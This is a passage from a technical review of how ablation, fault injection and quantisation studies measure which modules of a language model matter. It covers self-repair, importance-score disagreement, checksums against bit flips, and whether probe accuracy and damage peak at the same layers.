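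Each expert has its own down-projection, so a single weight in it could produce a massive activation, just as in an ordinary feed-forward unit. That expert could then affect far more tokens than the router sends to it, because other tokens attend to the ones it processes. This would make the number of tokens an expert processes a poor measure of its importance, and pruning an expert because it processes few tokens could remove values that the rest of the model depends on.

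### A vital component with a simple job

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more detailed example of a component that does nothing elaborate but that the model still needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a small language model into simpler pieces called subcomponents. The model has 67 million weights and four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

Each subcomponent is a matrix uvᵀ, which measures how far the input points in direction v and adds a proportional amount of direction u to the output. The method looks for subcomponents that add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed for any one token. It also tests whether those not needed for a token can be removed in any combination, including the ones an optimiser chooses to cause the most damage. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and about 205 for a typical token.

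In one example, the input was an opening angle bracket followed by two letters separated by a comma, and the model had to predict the closing bracket. It gave the correct bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed groups of subcomponents to find out what each contributed.

Removing the layer 2 attention unit's output at the last letter reduced this probability to 0.02. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but of the wrong kind. The probability of a round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. The unit evidently carried information about which kind of bracket was open.

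In layer 3, removing all but one of the attention unit's output subcomponents lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues call it a "bias" subcomponent and think it is probably vital because it sets the typical size of the activations. Their evidence is that it strongly influences many later parts of the network. They do not think it performs any sophisticated computation.

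This resembles the effect of a super weight, but the explanation is tentative. The example covers a single prompt in a very small model, and the subcomponent could also influence later parts strongly because it carries useful information. A direct test would replace its output with a constant of the same size. If the prediction recovered, the model would have needed only the constant.

The layer 2 unit also has a bias-like subcomponent, but keeping only that one still reduced the probability of the correct bracket to below 0.001 in the most demanding version of the test. Removing either attention unit's output therefore ruined the same prediction for different reasons. In layer 2 the model lost information about the bracket, while in layer 3 it probably lost a signal that keeps later calculations on the right scale.

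## Does a large drop after damage prove that a module matters?

Suppose that removing one layer of a language model lowers its score on a mathematics test from 60% to 20%, while removing another layer makes no difference. It is natural to conclude that the model relies on the first layer for mathematics and does not use the second. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that often fail:

- The damage takes away only what the module contributes, and the rest of the network works as usual.
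- No other part of the network makes up for the loss.
- The test score measures the ability in question.
- The result would be similar with other test questions, other random choices and other reasonable ways of scoring importance.

### Inputs that the network never met in training

If a researcher sets a module's output to zero, later modules may fail simply because they have never received such an input. Performance can then drop sharply even if the module contributed little information to the task. Whether this happens depends on what replaces the output.

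Suppose a module outputs 11 for a question and 9 for a statement, in text where the two are equally common. A later module chooses the final punctuation mark by checking whether this number is above or below 10, and guesses if it is exactly 10. The difference between 9 and 11 does not affect how the later module chooses the words within the sentence, but a number far from 10 makes those calculations go wrong.

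| Replacement for the output | Value | Correct punctuation | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 100% | Normal |
| Zero | 0 | 50% | Fails |
| Mean | 10 | 50% | Normal |
| Resampled from another sentence | 9 or 11 | 50% | Normal |

All three ablations show that the network needs the module for punctuation. Only zero ablation makes the module look critical for choosing words, even though the network doesn't use the module's information for that task.

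*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value for activations. Mean and resampled ablation keep a network closer to its usual activations because they delete only the information that varies between inputs.

An average output can also be unfamiliar to the network, since no sentence in the example produces an output of 10. Resampling always uses an output that the module does produce, but that output may contradict the rest of the input. For example, if a module normally passes on a name from the text, resampling can pass on the wrong name, which may do more harm than passing on none.

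*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a module's output with a constant chosen to reduce performance as little as possible. If performance still falls sharply, a badly chosen constant can't be the reason, so the network probably relied on information in the output that varied with the input.

The choice of replacement affects the results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero and mean ablation while reducing a model to the parts that one task needs. Zero ablation required keeping more parts to maintain good performance, presumably because some of them mattered only for their average output.

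A language model normalises the sum of its modules' outputs before predicting a token, so if an ablation shrinks the sum, every remaining contribution grows. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect by ablating one attention head in Pythia-160M and looking at the tokens where it had contributed most. The sum shrank on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token.

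Other interventions have similar problems. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push a network's internal representations outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases in which the harmful shifts are known, so researchers can check methods for detecting them. It also cites evidence that the estimated effect of replacing an activation includes interactions with other parts of the network, and that these interactions grow with the difference between the old and new values. This is another reason to be careful about setting a module's output to zero, which may be far from its normal value.

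One reply is that a module matters even if it supplies only a constant. If someone deletes the invented module to save memory, the network loses the 10 it supplied and fails. Zero ablation is therefore a good test of whether a module can be left out, while mean ablation is a better test of whether the network uses the information in the module's output. Removing a super weight does real damage, even if the weight mainly keeps later calculations on the right scale.

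*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted a transformer's layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial for perplexity. The model clearly needs that layer, but the drop in performance doesn't show that the layer performs most of the computation behind its predictions. Replacing the layer's output with its average would help to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving later layers inputs at an unfamiliar scale.

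### Two modules that supply the same answer

A small drop can be just as misleading. Suppose modules A and B can each produce the signal for the answer "Paris", and the network answers correctly if it receives this signal from at least one of them. Accuracy stays at 100% if only one module is removed, but falls to zero if both are. Testing one module at a time therefore gives each a score of zero. Averaging each module's drop over both orders of removal gives a more sensible result. Removing the first module doesn't lower accuracy and removing the second lowers it by 100 points, so each module scores 50.

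B might also be a backup that produces the signal only when A does not. A then does all the work in the intact network, but removing it still has no effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this case and a related one with a simple model:

y = x + f

Here x is a module's contribution, which normally equals u, and f is the response of a later module.

- **Self-repair:** f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise. The output y is u whether or not the first module works.
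- **Erasure:** f is always −x. The output y is 0 whether or not the first module works.

If u is 5, setting x to zero doesn't change the final output under either self-repair or erasure, so a test that measures only that output can't distinguish them. With self-repair, the module normally supplies the whole output, whereas with erasure, a later module cancels everything it supplies.

McGrath and colleagues looked for these patterns in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token. They compared this with the fall in the score after ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as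 large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward units that normally lower the predicted token's score lowered it less after an ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

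Self-repair on this scale can reverse the ranking of two layers by importance. If one layer contributes 10 points and later layers restore 70% of the loss, removing it causes a drop of 3 points. Removing a layer that contributes only 4 points causes a drop of 4 if nothing compensates, so the second layer looks more important. McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components may be more likely to withstand ablation. They also found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

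### How much of this is repair?

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-1B and other models, many later heads showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was lost.

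Part of the effect needs no backup module, because it comes from the final normalisation. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after ablation, and no later module responds, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

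More recent studies suggest that much of the remaining "repair" comes from opposing contributions that were already balanced before any damage. These studies often use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply "Mary". Some heads promote the right name and others push against it. When researchers remove the heads that promote it, the others push against it less, which looks like repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes a rule for how heads respond to an ablation, and finds that all seven heads that follow it on this task push against the right name.

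In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar balance between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, all except GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. On about 100,000 tokens, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern developed during training. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer tended to add something in the missing direction, especially in the earlier part of the network.

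Calculations by Patrawala and colleagues also show how a neighbouring layer can hide or exaggerate damage. For a small change Δ in certain directions, the next layer adds approximately λΔ, making the total change (1 + λ)Δ. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5. At −1, the next layer cancels the change, while at 0.5 it makes the change one and a half times as large. Removing a whole layer is a much larger change, so this calculation may not apply. They also warn that the state this removal produces never occurs in normal use.

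Real backups exist alongside these counterweights. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Earlier research had identified three main heads and eight backups for the task with names. The paper first ranked all heads except the three main ones by the effect of removing each one alone. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the paper instead ranked the heads by how much their effect grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure rose to 94%.

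Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup heads responded more strongly, while the heads that normally suppress copied words weakened. By the tenth removal, those heads had almost no suppression left to lose. A head that looks dispensable in an intact model may therefore matter more in one that has already lost other parts.

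Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance varies enormously between components, so the most important ones usually stand out even if the test underestimates them. Ablation is more likely to mislead when a component is borderline or when other components compensate fully for its loss. Some redundancy is to be expected if, as Lad and colleagues propose, the later half of a language model includes a stage of "prediction ensembling", in which several components contribute to the same prediction.

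### Different scores choose different layers

Different importance scores measure different things, so even a perfect measure of the damage from removing a layer would not settle which layers are important. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* ranked the layers of 14 models twice, once by the loss from skipping each layer and once by how much its weights changed in fine-tuning. It then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

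| Models | Average rank correlation | First layer's share of all ablation damage |
|---|---|---|
| Eight transformers, up to 14 billion weights | −0.39 | 62% |
| Two transformers, 32 and 70 billion weights | 0.04 | About 60% |
| Four Mamba models (state space) | 0.24 | 19% |

In the transformers, ablation always selected the first layer, along with scattered others that varied with the task. The changes from fine-tuning were mostly near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, ablation typically selected layers 0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31, while the layers selected by fine-tuning changes were between 24 and 31. In the Mamba models, ablation tended to select layers near both ends, while fine-tuning changes tended to select layers in the middle.

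The proposed explanation is that removing an early layer causes a large drop in performance because all later layers rely on its output. The last layers affect the output more directly and can change without disturbing earlier calculations.

The two scores still disagree in transformers when the first layer is excluded, with an average correlation of −0.35 across the eight smaller models. But the pattern varies. The correlation was only −0.06 in Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-8B, it was −0.07 when both scores were restricted to attention units and 0.15 when they were restricted to feed-forward units. The scores clearly measure different things, but they do not always select units at opposite ends of a transformer.

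### Testing the rankings

To test whether a ranking mattered in practice, the paper fine-tuned only the highest-ranked layers, usually about a sixth of the total, and then only the lowest-ranked ones. The ranking passed on a task if fine-tuning the highest-ranked layers gave the better result. The table shows the results for one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run.

| Ranking | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
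|---|---|---|
| Change in fine-tuning | 4 of 7 tasks | 3 of 7 tasks |
| Ablation | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Size of gradient | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Random | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

None of the rankings was clearly better than a random one. Over three seeds, the fine-tuning ranking passed 13 of 21 comparisons (62%) in each model, while random rankings passed about 57% in one model and 63% in the other. Results could also vary widely with the seed alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuning ranking passed on three of the seven tasks with one seed, six with another and four with the third.

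The measure of success mattered at least as much. These tests often used perplexity even when a task had its own score, such as the share of programs that run correctly. A further experiment used the tasks' own scores for six transformers and varied the number of layers trained. The layers that changed most in fine-tuning won only 63 of 240 comparisons.

The results for Mamba-790m also depended on the version of the test. The fine-tuning ranking passed on nine of ten tasks in one set of results, and on six or seven of ten in another set that used three seeds. When the test used the tasks' own scores and two different seeds, the ranking passed on three of nine tasks both times. This was hardly better than a random ranking, which passed on three and two.

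Changing the ranking could also reverse the conclusion for a single task. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, the fine-tuning score passed in nine of ten transformers and ablation in two. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, the fine-tuning score passed in three and ablation in nine.

The fine-tuning score did better at predicting forgetting. The paper measured forgetting by training the same few layers on one task and then on another, and recording how much perplexity on the first task rose. In transformers, it rose 3.24-fold on average when the trained layers were those that change most, and 2.33-fold when they were those that change least. Qwen3-0.6B accounted for a large part of this gap, but the direction was the same in all five transformers. The state space models showed almost no difference on average (2.11-fold and 2.00-fold), although individual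 models had large differences in opposite directions.

These checks show that a score called "importance" needs a stated purpose and a random control to test whether it serves that purpose. Ablation could still measure what a model needs, since choosing which layers to train is a different problem.

### What a sound study would report

The best way to supplement a single ablation result would be to repeat the test with different replacements for the module's output. If zero ablation ruins performance but mean ablation doesn't, the network probably needs a constant from the module. If zero, mean and resampled ablation all ruin performance, the damage is more likely to come from losing useful information. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed, which both keep the network closer to its usual state. Reducing the output in steps, as Patrawala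 and colleagues did, would also show whether the damage grows gradually or appears only when the output is far from normal.

A study should compare the chosen modules with random ones of the same type and size. The first layer of a transformer is often exceptional, so it helps to report results separately for random groups with and without it.

Results from one seed or a small test need particular care. Suppose a researcher removes each of 32 layers in turn and tests the model on 100 questions. If each removal turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right on average, there is no real drop, but chance would still typically move the score by about 4.5 percentage points. If the tests vary independently, the largest of the 32 measured drops would average about nine points. The researcher can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the layer with one set of questions and measuring its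 drop with another. Resampled ablation adds its own randomness. McGrath and colleagues used outputs from 15 alternative prompts and still found large differences between them.

Layers that tolerate rewinding alone often fail when rewound together, so studies that test single modules should also test at least some pairs. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, which is manageable for a short test, but 144 attention heads form 10,296. Removing the most important heads first and then testing each of the rest, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did, takes much less computation. This can reveal heads that back up the removed ones, but it can miss redundancy among other heads or in larger groups.

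The metric should match the claim. Damaging a module can affect perplexity, multiple-choice scores and written answers differently, so reporting all three would show whether the module matters broadly or only for one kind of test.

To support claims about generalisation, a study also needs to measure training and test error before and after the damage, since a module can be essential to performance without keeping the gap between the two errors small. For a language model, this means measuring the loss on documents from its training data and on similar documents outside that data. Benchmark scores alone can show which layers a model needs, but not which ones narrow the gap.

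## Should testing and monitoring concentrate on the critical modules?

If damage to a few modules causes most of the harm, a tester with limited time might start with those modules, though how often each module fails also matters. Monitoring means reading a working model's activations for signs of a property such as deception, so a good place for a monitor is one where the property shows clearly, whether or not damage there would hurt performance.

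### Random hardware faults

Bits stored in a computer chip occasionally flip, for instance when a high-energy particle strikes the chip. Engineers call this a soft error because it corrupts data without breaking the chip. In fault-injection experiments, researchers deliberately flip bits while a model runs and compare its output with what it normally produces.

The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit flips. The common float16 format uses one bit for a number's sign, five for its exponent, which sets the number's size, and ten for its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, while flipping the lowest digit bit changes it by less than 0.001. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single flips into three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights. In one of them, Phi-3.5-mini, flips in the highest exponent bit reduced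 accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 62.8%. Flips in other positions left it above 80%.

When Huang and colleagues placed the flips at random, accuracy averaged over the three models fell by up to about four percentage points on multiple-choice tests and five on tasks with written answers. They then put the same fault in each transformer block in turn, while the model was calculating its first output token. On the ARC science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without faults, 81.3% to 82.2% with a fault in any one of the first 29 blocks, and 80.2% to 80.4% with a fault in any one of the last three. They suggest that later blocks normally dampen a disturbance, and that too few blocks remain after a fault near the output.

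The last three blocks are slightly more sensitive to faults than the earlier ones. At the midpoint of each range, a fault causes a loss of about 3.5 points in the earlier blocks and 4.9 in the last three. The last three make up 9% of the 32 blocks and would account for about 13% of the expected loss if faults struck every block equally often. Testing only those three would miss the sources of the other 87%.

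The type of matrix mattered more than the depth. Within the last block, a fault in the feed-forward unit's down-projection lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points in the three models. The projection at the start of the same unit was the most tolerant part. Huang and colleagues explain that an error spreads out when a projection expands a list of numbers and becomes concentrated when a projection shortens it. Another possible reason is that the down-projection adds its output directly to the residual connection. Super weights, which were found in a different kind of experiment, also lie in down-projections.

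Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found a different pattern across depth. They flipped bits in the registers that a graphics processor's instructions use, so a fault could also corrupt a memory address or crash the program. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first layer was by far the most vulnerable, with an error rate of nearly 30%, and the rate fell quickly in the layers after it. In Qwen3-0.6B, layer 18 stood out. *ReaLM* (2025), an earlier fault-injection study, reports instead that layers behave similarly, with the earlier ones somewhat more vulnerable.

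The studies may disagree partly because they count errors differently. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as an error, while Huang and colleagues count only wrong answers. A disturbance in the first layer could change the wording of a response but leave its answer correct. Chance also contributes, since it can create small peaks in the error rate, though not one of 30%. Chai and colleagues injected 5,000 faults into each model, or about 180 for each of 28 layers, so an error rate of 5% has a standard error of at least 1.6 points.

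The output head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each possible token, was the most vulnerable type of component in all six models tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the faults that changed the output head's result also made the model's output wrong. The figure was about 3% to 6% for attention and feed-forward units, and generally below 2% for layer normalisation.

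Most of these experiments flip one bit at a time, but faults in real chips are more complex. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor, and only a minority of the resulting bit-flip patterns were single-bit flips. In Phi-3.5-mini, average accuracy over 13 tasks was 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two flips in the same weight.

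### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Knowing where faults do most harm helps engineers decide where to put protection. One protection that takes little compute is a checksum, which works because matrix multiplication preserves sums. Suppose a layer adds the two numbers in each input, so (1, 2) gives 3 and (3, 4) gives 7. The sum of the inputs, (4, 6), then gives 10, which equals 3 + 7. If a fault changes the 7 to 71, the outputs add up to 74 instead of 10, and engineers can detect the fault from the mismatch.

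Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to the matrices that keep the data the same size or shrink it, mainly the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward units. They also tested two other protections.

| Protection | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums on selected matrices | Prevents 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults | Covers about 31% of the matrix calculations |
| 8-bit calculation in down-projections (Phi-3.5-mini) | Recovers 1.3 points on ARC and 2.4 on BoolQ when a fault occurs | Loses 0.8 and 1.1 points when none occurs |
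| Generating the first token twice | Detects 82% of harmful faults in the stages tested | Takes 3.4% longer to produce the first token |

The checksum result is the best evidence here for concentrating protection, since less than a third of the calculations accounted for at least four fifths of the damage. Huang and colleagues estimated the overhead by counting arithmetic operations rather than timing it, so concentrating protection could save less time on a real system.

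The 8-bit method looks much less useful once we account for how rare faults are. On ARC, it gains 1.25 points in runs with a fault and loses 0.81 in runs without one. If a share p of runs have a fault, the method helps overall only when 1.25p is larger than 0.81(1 − p), which means more than 39% of runs must have a fault. On BoolQ, the threshold is 31%. A protection for a sensitive module therefore has to leave performance almost unchanged when there is no fault.

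Generating the first token twice and comparing the results requires no ranking of modules. Because this check reruns the whole network, it can detect a fault in a module that nobody thought important. But it can miss faults that corrupt the stored context, because both runs then start from the same wrong information.

*FT2*, by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, also limits protection to critical layers. *TrainSDC* (2026) shows what such selective checks can miss when faults occur during training. Its two checks flagged 71% of 1,209 injected faults in Llama-3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B, with one false alarm in 1,628 normal training steps. They caught every fault that directly corrupted the part of the attention calculation they protected. But they caught only 41% to 43% of the smallest faults, which changed ten values, compared with 78% to 86% of those that changed 100,000. Smaller faults may do less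 harm, so the share of faults caught doesn't measure how much harm the checks prevent.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's weights to a small set of values that need fewer bits. It changes every weight slightly, unlike a hardware fault, and developers can choose how much precision each module keeps. With four bits, a weight can take 16 values, with 15 gaps between them. Three bits give seven gaps, and two bits give three. If the values are evenly spaced, the typical squared rounding error rises by a factor of (15/7)², or 4.6, from four bits to three, and by (7/3)², or 5.4, from three to two.

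*From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) reports similar factors in estimated damage, about five for the first step and five to seven for the second, for every layer it scored. Sensitivity varied far more between layers. The most sensitive layer was 41 times as sensitive as the least sensitive one in GPT-2, and 135 times in Mistral, a larger language model.

Studies disagree about where the sensitive layers are. *MXSens* (2026) quantises one layer at a time and measures the change in the model's final output. *dMX* (2026) searches for good mixtures of 4-bit and 8-bit weights and counts how often each matrix stays at 8 bits.

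| Study | Model | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|
| *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* | GPT-2 | Block 3 of 12 |
| *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* | Mistral | Last layers |
| *MXSens* | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Early layers |
| *MXSens* | Qwen1.5-7B | Middle layers |
| *dMX* | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | First few and last layers |

Importance scores often disagree, which may explain why two of these studies place the sensitive layers of Mistral models at opposite ends of the network. *Beyond Outliers* (2026) likewise found layers that look safe on a numerical score but are still significantly damaged. A rule such as "protect the early layers" may therefore fail on another model, or even on the same model with a different score.

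Studies agree more about which types of matrix are sensitive. In *dMX*, the down-projections and the attention units' value matrices were the most sensitive, while the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token receives, were almost always safe to store in four bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on a family of mixture-of-experts models, attributes nearly half of the estimated damage from 4-bit weights to the output head. Attention and state space matrices came next, and the experts were comparatively robust. The output head was also the most vulnerable component in Chai and colleagues' fault experiments.

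The Nemotron developers used these estimates to choose a format qᵢ for each module i. If Sᵢ(qᵢ) is the estimated damage from that format, nᵢ the number of weights and b(qᵢ) the bits per weight, the task is to

minimise Σ Sᵢ(qᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ b(qᵢ) ≤ b̄ Σ nᵢ

where b̄ is the average number of bits they can afford. The solution mostly gives the experts four bits, because they hold most of the weights and tolerate rounding well, and keeps higher precision for the output head. Protecting a small module in this way is cheap. If 1% of a model's weights keep 16 bits and the rest use four, the average is 4.12 bits, or 3% more memory than four bits throughout.

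Mixed precision can also give better results for the same memory. *FAMPWQ* (2026) reports lower perplexity than with uniform 4-bit weights at a comparable average precision. However, *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* found that a better sensitivity estimate helps only where bits are hard to allocate, mainly below four bits per weight. With more bits, most layers do well enough that their ranking hardly matters.

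At very low precision, damage to a few layers can be impossible for later layers to repair. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) stored the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at two bits and left the other 30 at 16 bits. Accuracy fell from 100% to 41.65% on questions that the original model had answered correctly. The first two layers therefore need more than two bits, but this result doesn't show that they need more precision than any other pair of layers.

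### How much of the risk lies in the critical modules

The expected loss from faults in a module is the chance that a fault strikes it multiplied by the average damage when one does. Suppose one layer holds 1% of a model's weights and a fault there costs 60 points of accuracy, while a fault in the other 99% costs 0.5 points on average. If faults fall in proportion to the number of weights, each fault brings an expected loss of

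0.01 × 60 = 0.6 points from the small layer

0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 points from everything else

A fault in the small layer does 120 times as much damage as an average fault elsewhere, and the layer accounts for 55% of the risk. It is therefore a good place to start testing, but testing only that layer would miss the other 45%.

The critical layer's share falls from 55% to 38% if a fault elsewhere causes a drop of one point instead of half a point. A single-layer ablation study cannot determine which drop is correct, because it measures large drops well but half-point drops badly. The share also depends on how faults arise. Memory faults may be more frequent in layers with more weights, but mistakes in a program or in the training data need not follow that pattern.

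An average loss of 0.5 points could also mean either that every fault causes a loss of half a point, or that one fault in 200 causes a loss of 100 points and the rest cause none. In the second case, a handful of tests would probably find no problem.

When the aim is to estimate total risk from a fixed number of trials, the most precise estimate comes from giving each part trials in proportion to its share of the faults multiplied by the standard deviation of its losses. Suppose this standard deviation is 30 points in the small layer. If it is only 0.5 points in the tolerant part, the small layer should get 38% of the trials. If the tolerant part's losses come from one ruinous fault in 200, their standard deviation is about 7 points and the small layer should get only 4%, so rare disasters in the tolerant part are a reason to test it more.

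Such rare failures do occur. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped bits at random throughout the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three in every 10,000 bits. In 474 of 500 trials, perplexity stayed at or below 100, mostly close to its normal range. In the other 26, it rose above 100, the paper's threshold for catastrophic failure. The paper then replayed the faults from some of these trials one at a time and found single bits that could ruin the model on their own. At a failure rate of 5.2%, a tester needs 57 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

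### Testing modules in combination

Testing modules one at a time misses damage that occurs only when several fail together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 30 modules needs 30 tests of individual modules, 435 tests of pairs and 4,060 tests of triples. If each test takes a minute, the individual tests take half an hour, the pairs about seven hours and the triples nearly three days.

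Restricting the joint tests to critical modules saves time but leaves out many of the surprising cases. If five of the 30 modules are critical, they form only ten pairs, while the 25 tolerant modules form 300. Those 300 include any two modules that look unimportant alone because either can compensate for the other. Testing a random sample of all pairs is a reasonable compromise. If 5% of all pairs cause serious damage, a random sample of 60 has a better than 95% chance of including at least one damaging pair.

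Joint tests seem less necessary for scattered hardware faults. Averaged over the six models that Chai and colleagues tested, one random fault caused a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault acted independently, we would expect

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 85.9%

The two figures almost match, so the faults seem to have added up with little interaction. Combinations matter more when someone deliberately removes or compresses several modules, because those modules may include both a component and its backup.

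This favours a mixed plan that tests every module at least once, tests the critical ones more, and reserves a substantial share of the tests for randomly chosen modules and pairs. The random tests also protect against a mistaken ranking, which is a real possibility because rankings vary so much between studies.

### Damage and readability at different depths

For monitoring, the equivalent question is whether the layers where damage does most harm are also the layers where a probe works best. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared the two in three small language models with 12 or 24 layers. After fine-tuning, each model read a sequence of brackets and reported how many were still open at each point. Jiang trained a probe to read this number from the activations after each layer. He then removed the direction that the probe used and measured the fall in the model's own accuracy. If h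 is a token's list of activations and ŵ the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activations are

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

In all three models, the most harmful layer to disturb came before the layer with the most accurate probe.

| Model (layers numbered from 0) | Most accurate probe | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 12 layers | Layer 11 (98.8%) | Layer 7 (30 points) |
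| Mamba-130M, 24 layers | Layer 23 (99.0%) | Layer 19 (46 points) |
| Pythia-410M, 24 layers | Layer 22 (98.8%) | Layer 9 (21 points) |

Removing the probe's direction at Mamba's layer 23, where the probe was most accurate, lowered performance by less than one point. The count can remain readable there because the residual connection carries it forward, even if few later calculations use it. A disturbance at an earlier layer affects every later calculation.

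The gap between the layers is less certain than it appears in the table. Jiang fine-tuned each model only four times, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 to 23 points for each of the largest falls. In Pythia-160M, a probe could also read the number of open brackets within the first few layers, so a probe at layer 7 may be nearly as accurate as one at layer 11.

The experiment also disturbs only one direction rather than a whole module, and the rest of the paper is about this limitation. Suppose the activations hold the same number y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The information largely survived in this way in all 15 combinations of small model and task that Jiang tested. He therefore repeated the removal, training a new probe each time, and compared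 the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

On a simpler task, tracking whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even, removing a single direction had no clear effect in the two smaller pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Removing 256 directions eliminated 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, compared with less than 3% for random directions, so both models did depend on the readable information. Jiang did not repeat the 256-direction test at every layer, so we still don't know where they depend on that information most.

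### A summariser in which attention and ablation seem to agree

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, report closer agreement in T5-base, a model that summarises text. For each of the 12 layers that generate the summary, they measured how far the attention to the source text was from being evenly spread. They calculated this as the least work needed to even it out, where work is the amount of attention moved times the distance it moves. If all the attention is on the first of four words, one quarter has to move one place, another two and another three, which gives 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 1.5.

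The paper concludes that attention concentration and ablation both single out layers 3 and 12. Layer 3 had the most concentrated attention, and removing layer 12 did the most damage. But layer 9's attention was almost as concentrated as layer 3's (0.156 compared with 0.161), and the paper treats layer 9 as redundant. Layer 12's concentration was 0.071, almost the same as layer 1's.

The effects of ablating single layers are also very small. Removing layer 12 lowered ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a human summary, from 24.94 to 23.98. Removing layer 2 did more harm than removing layer 3, and removing layer 11 apparently raised the score by almost as much as removing layer 12 lowered it. The ablation test used only 50 summaries and the attention test only 100, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The clearest result came from removing several layers together. Removing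 the first two lowered the score by only 0.07, while removing the first three lowered it by 4.47.

The study provides less evidence about monitoring than the agreement suggests, because the attention measure did not predict the quality of T5's summaries at any layer. The layer-by-layer detection results come from another model, a six-layer German-to-English translator (layers 0 to 5) on which the researchers did no ablation. They looked for hallucinations, outputs with little or no connection to the source, in 3,414 translations.

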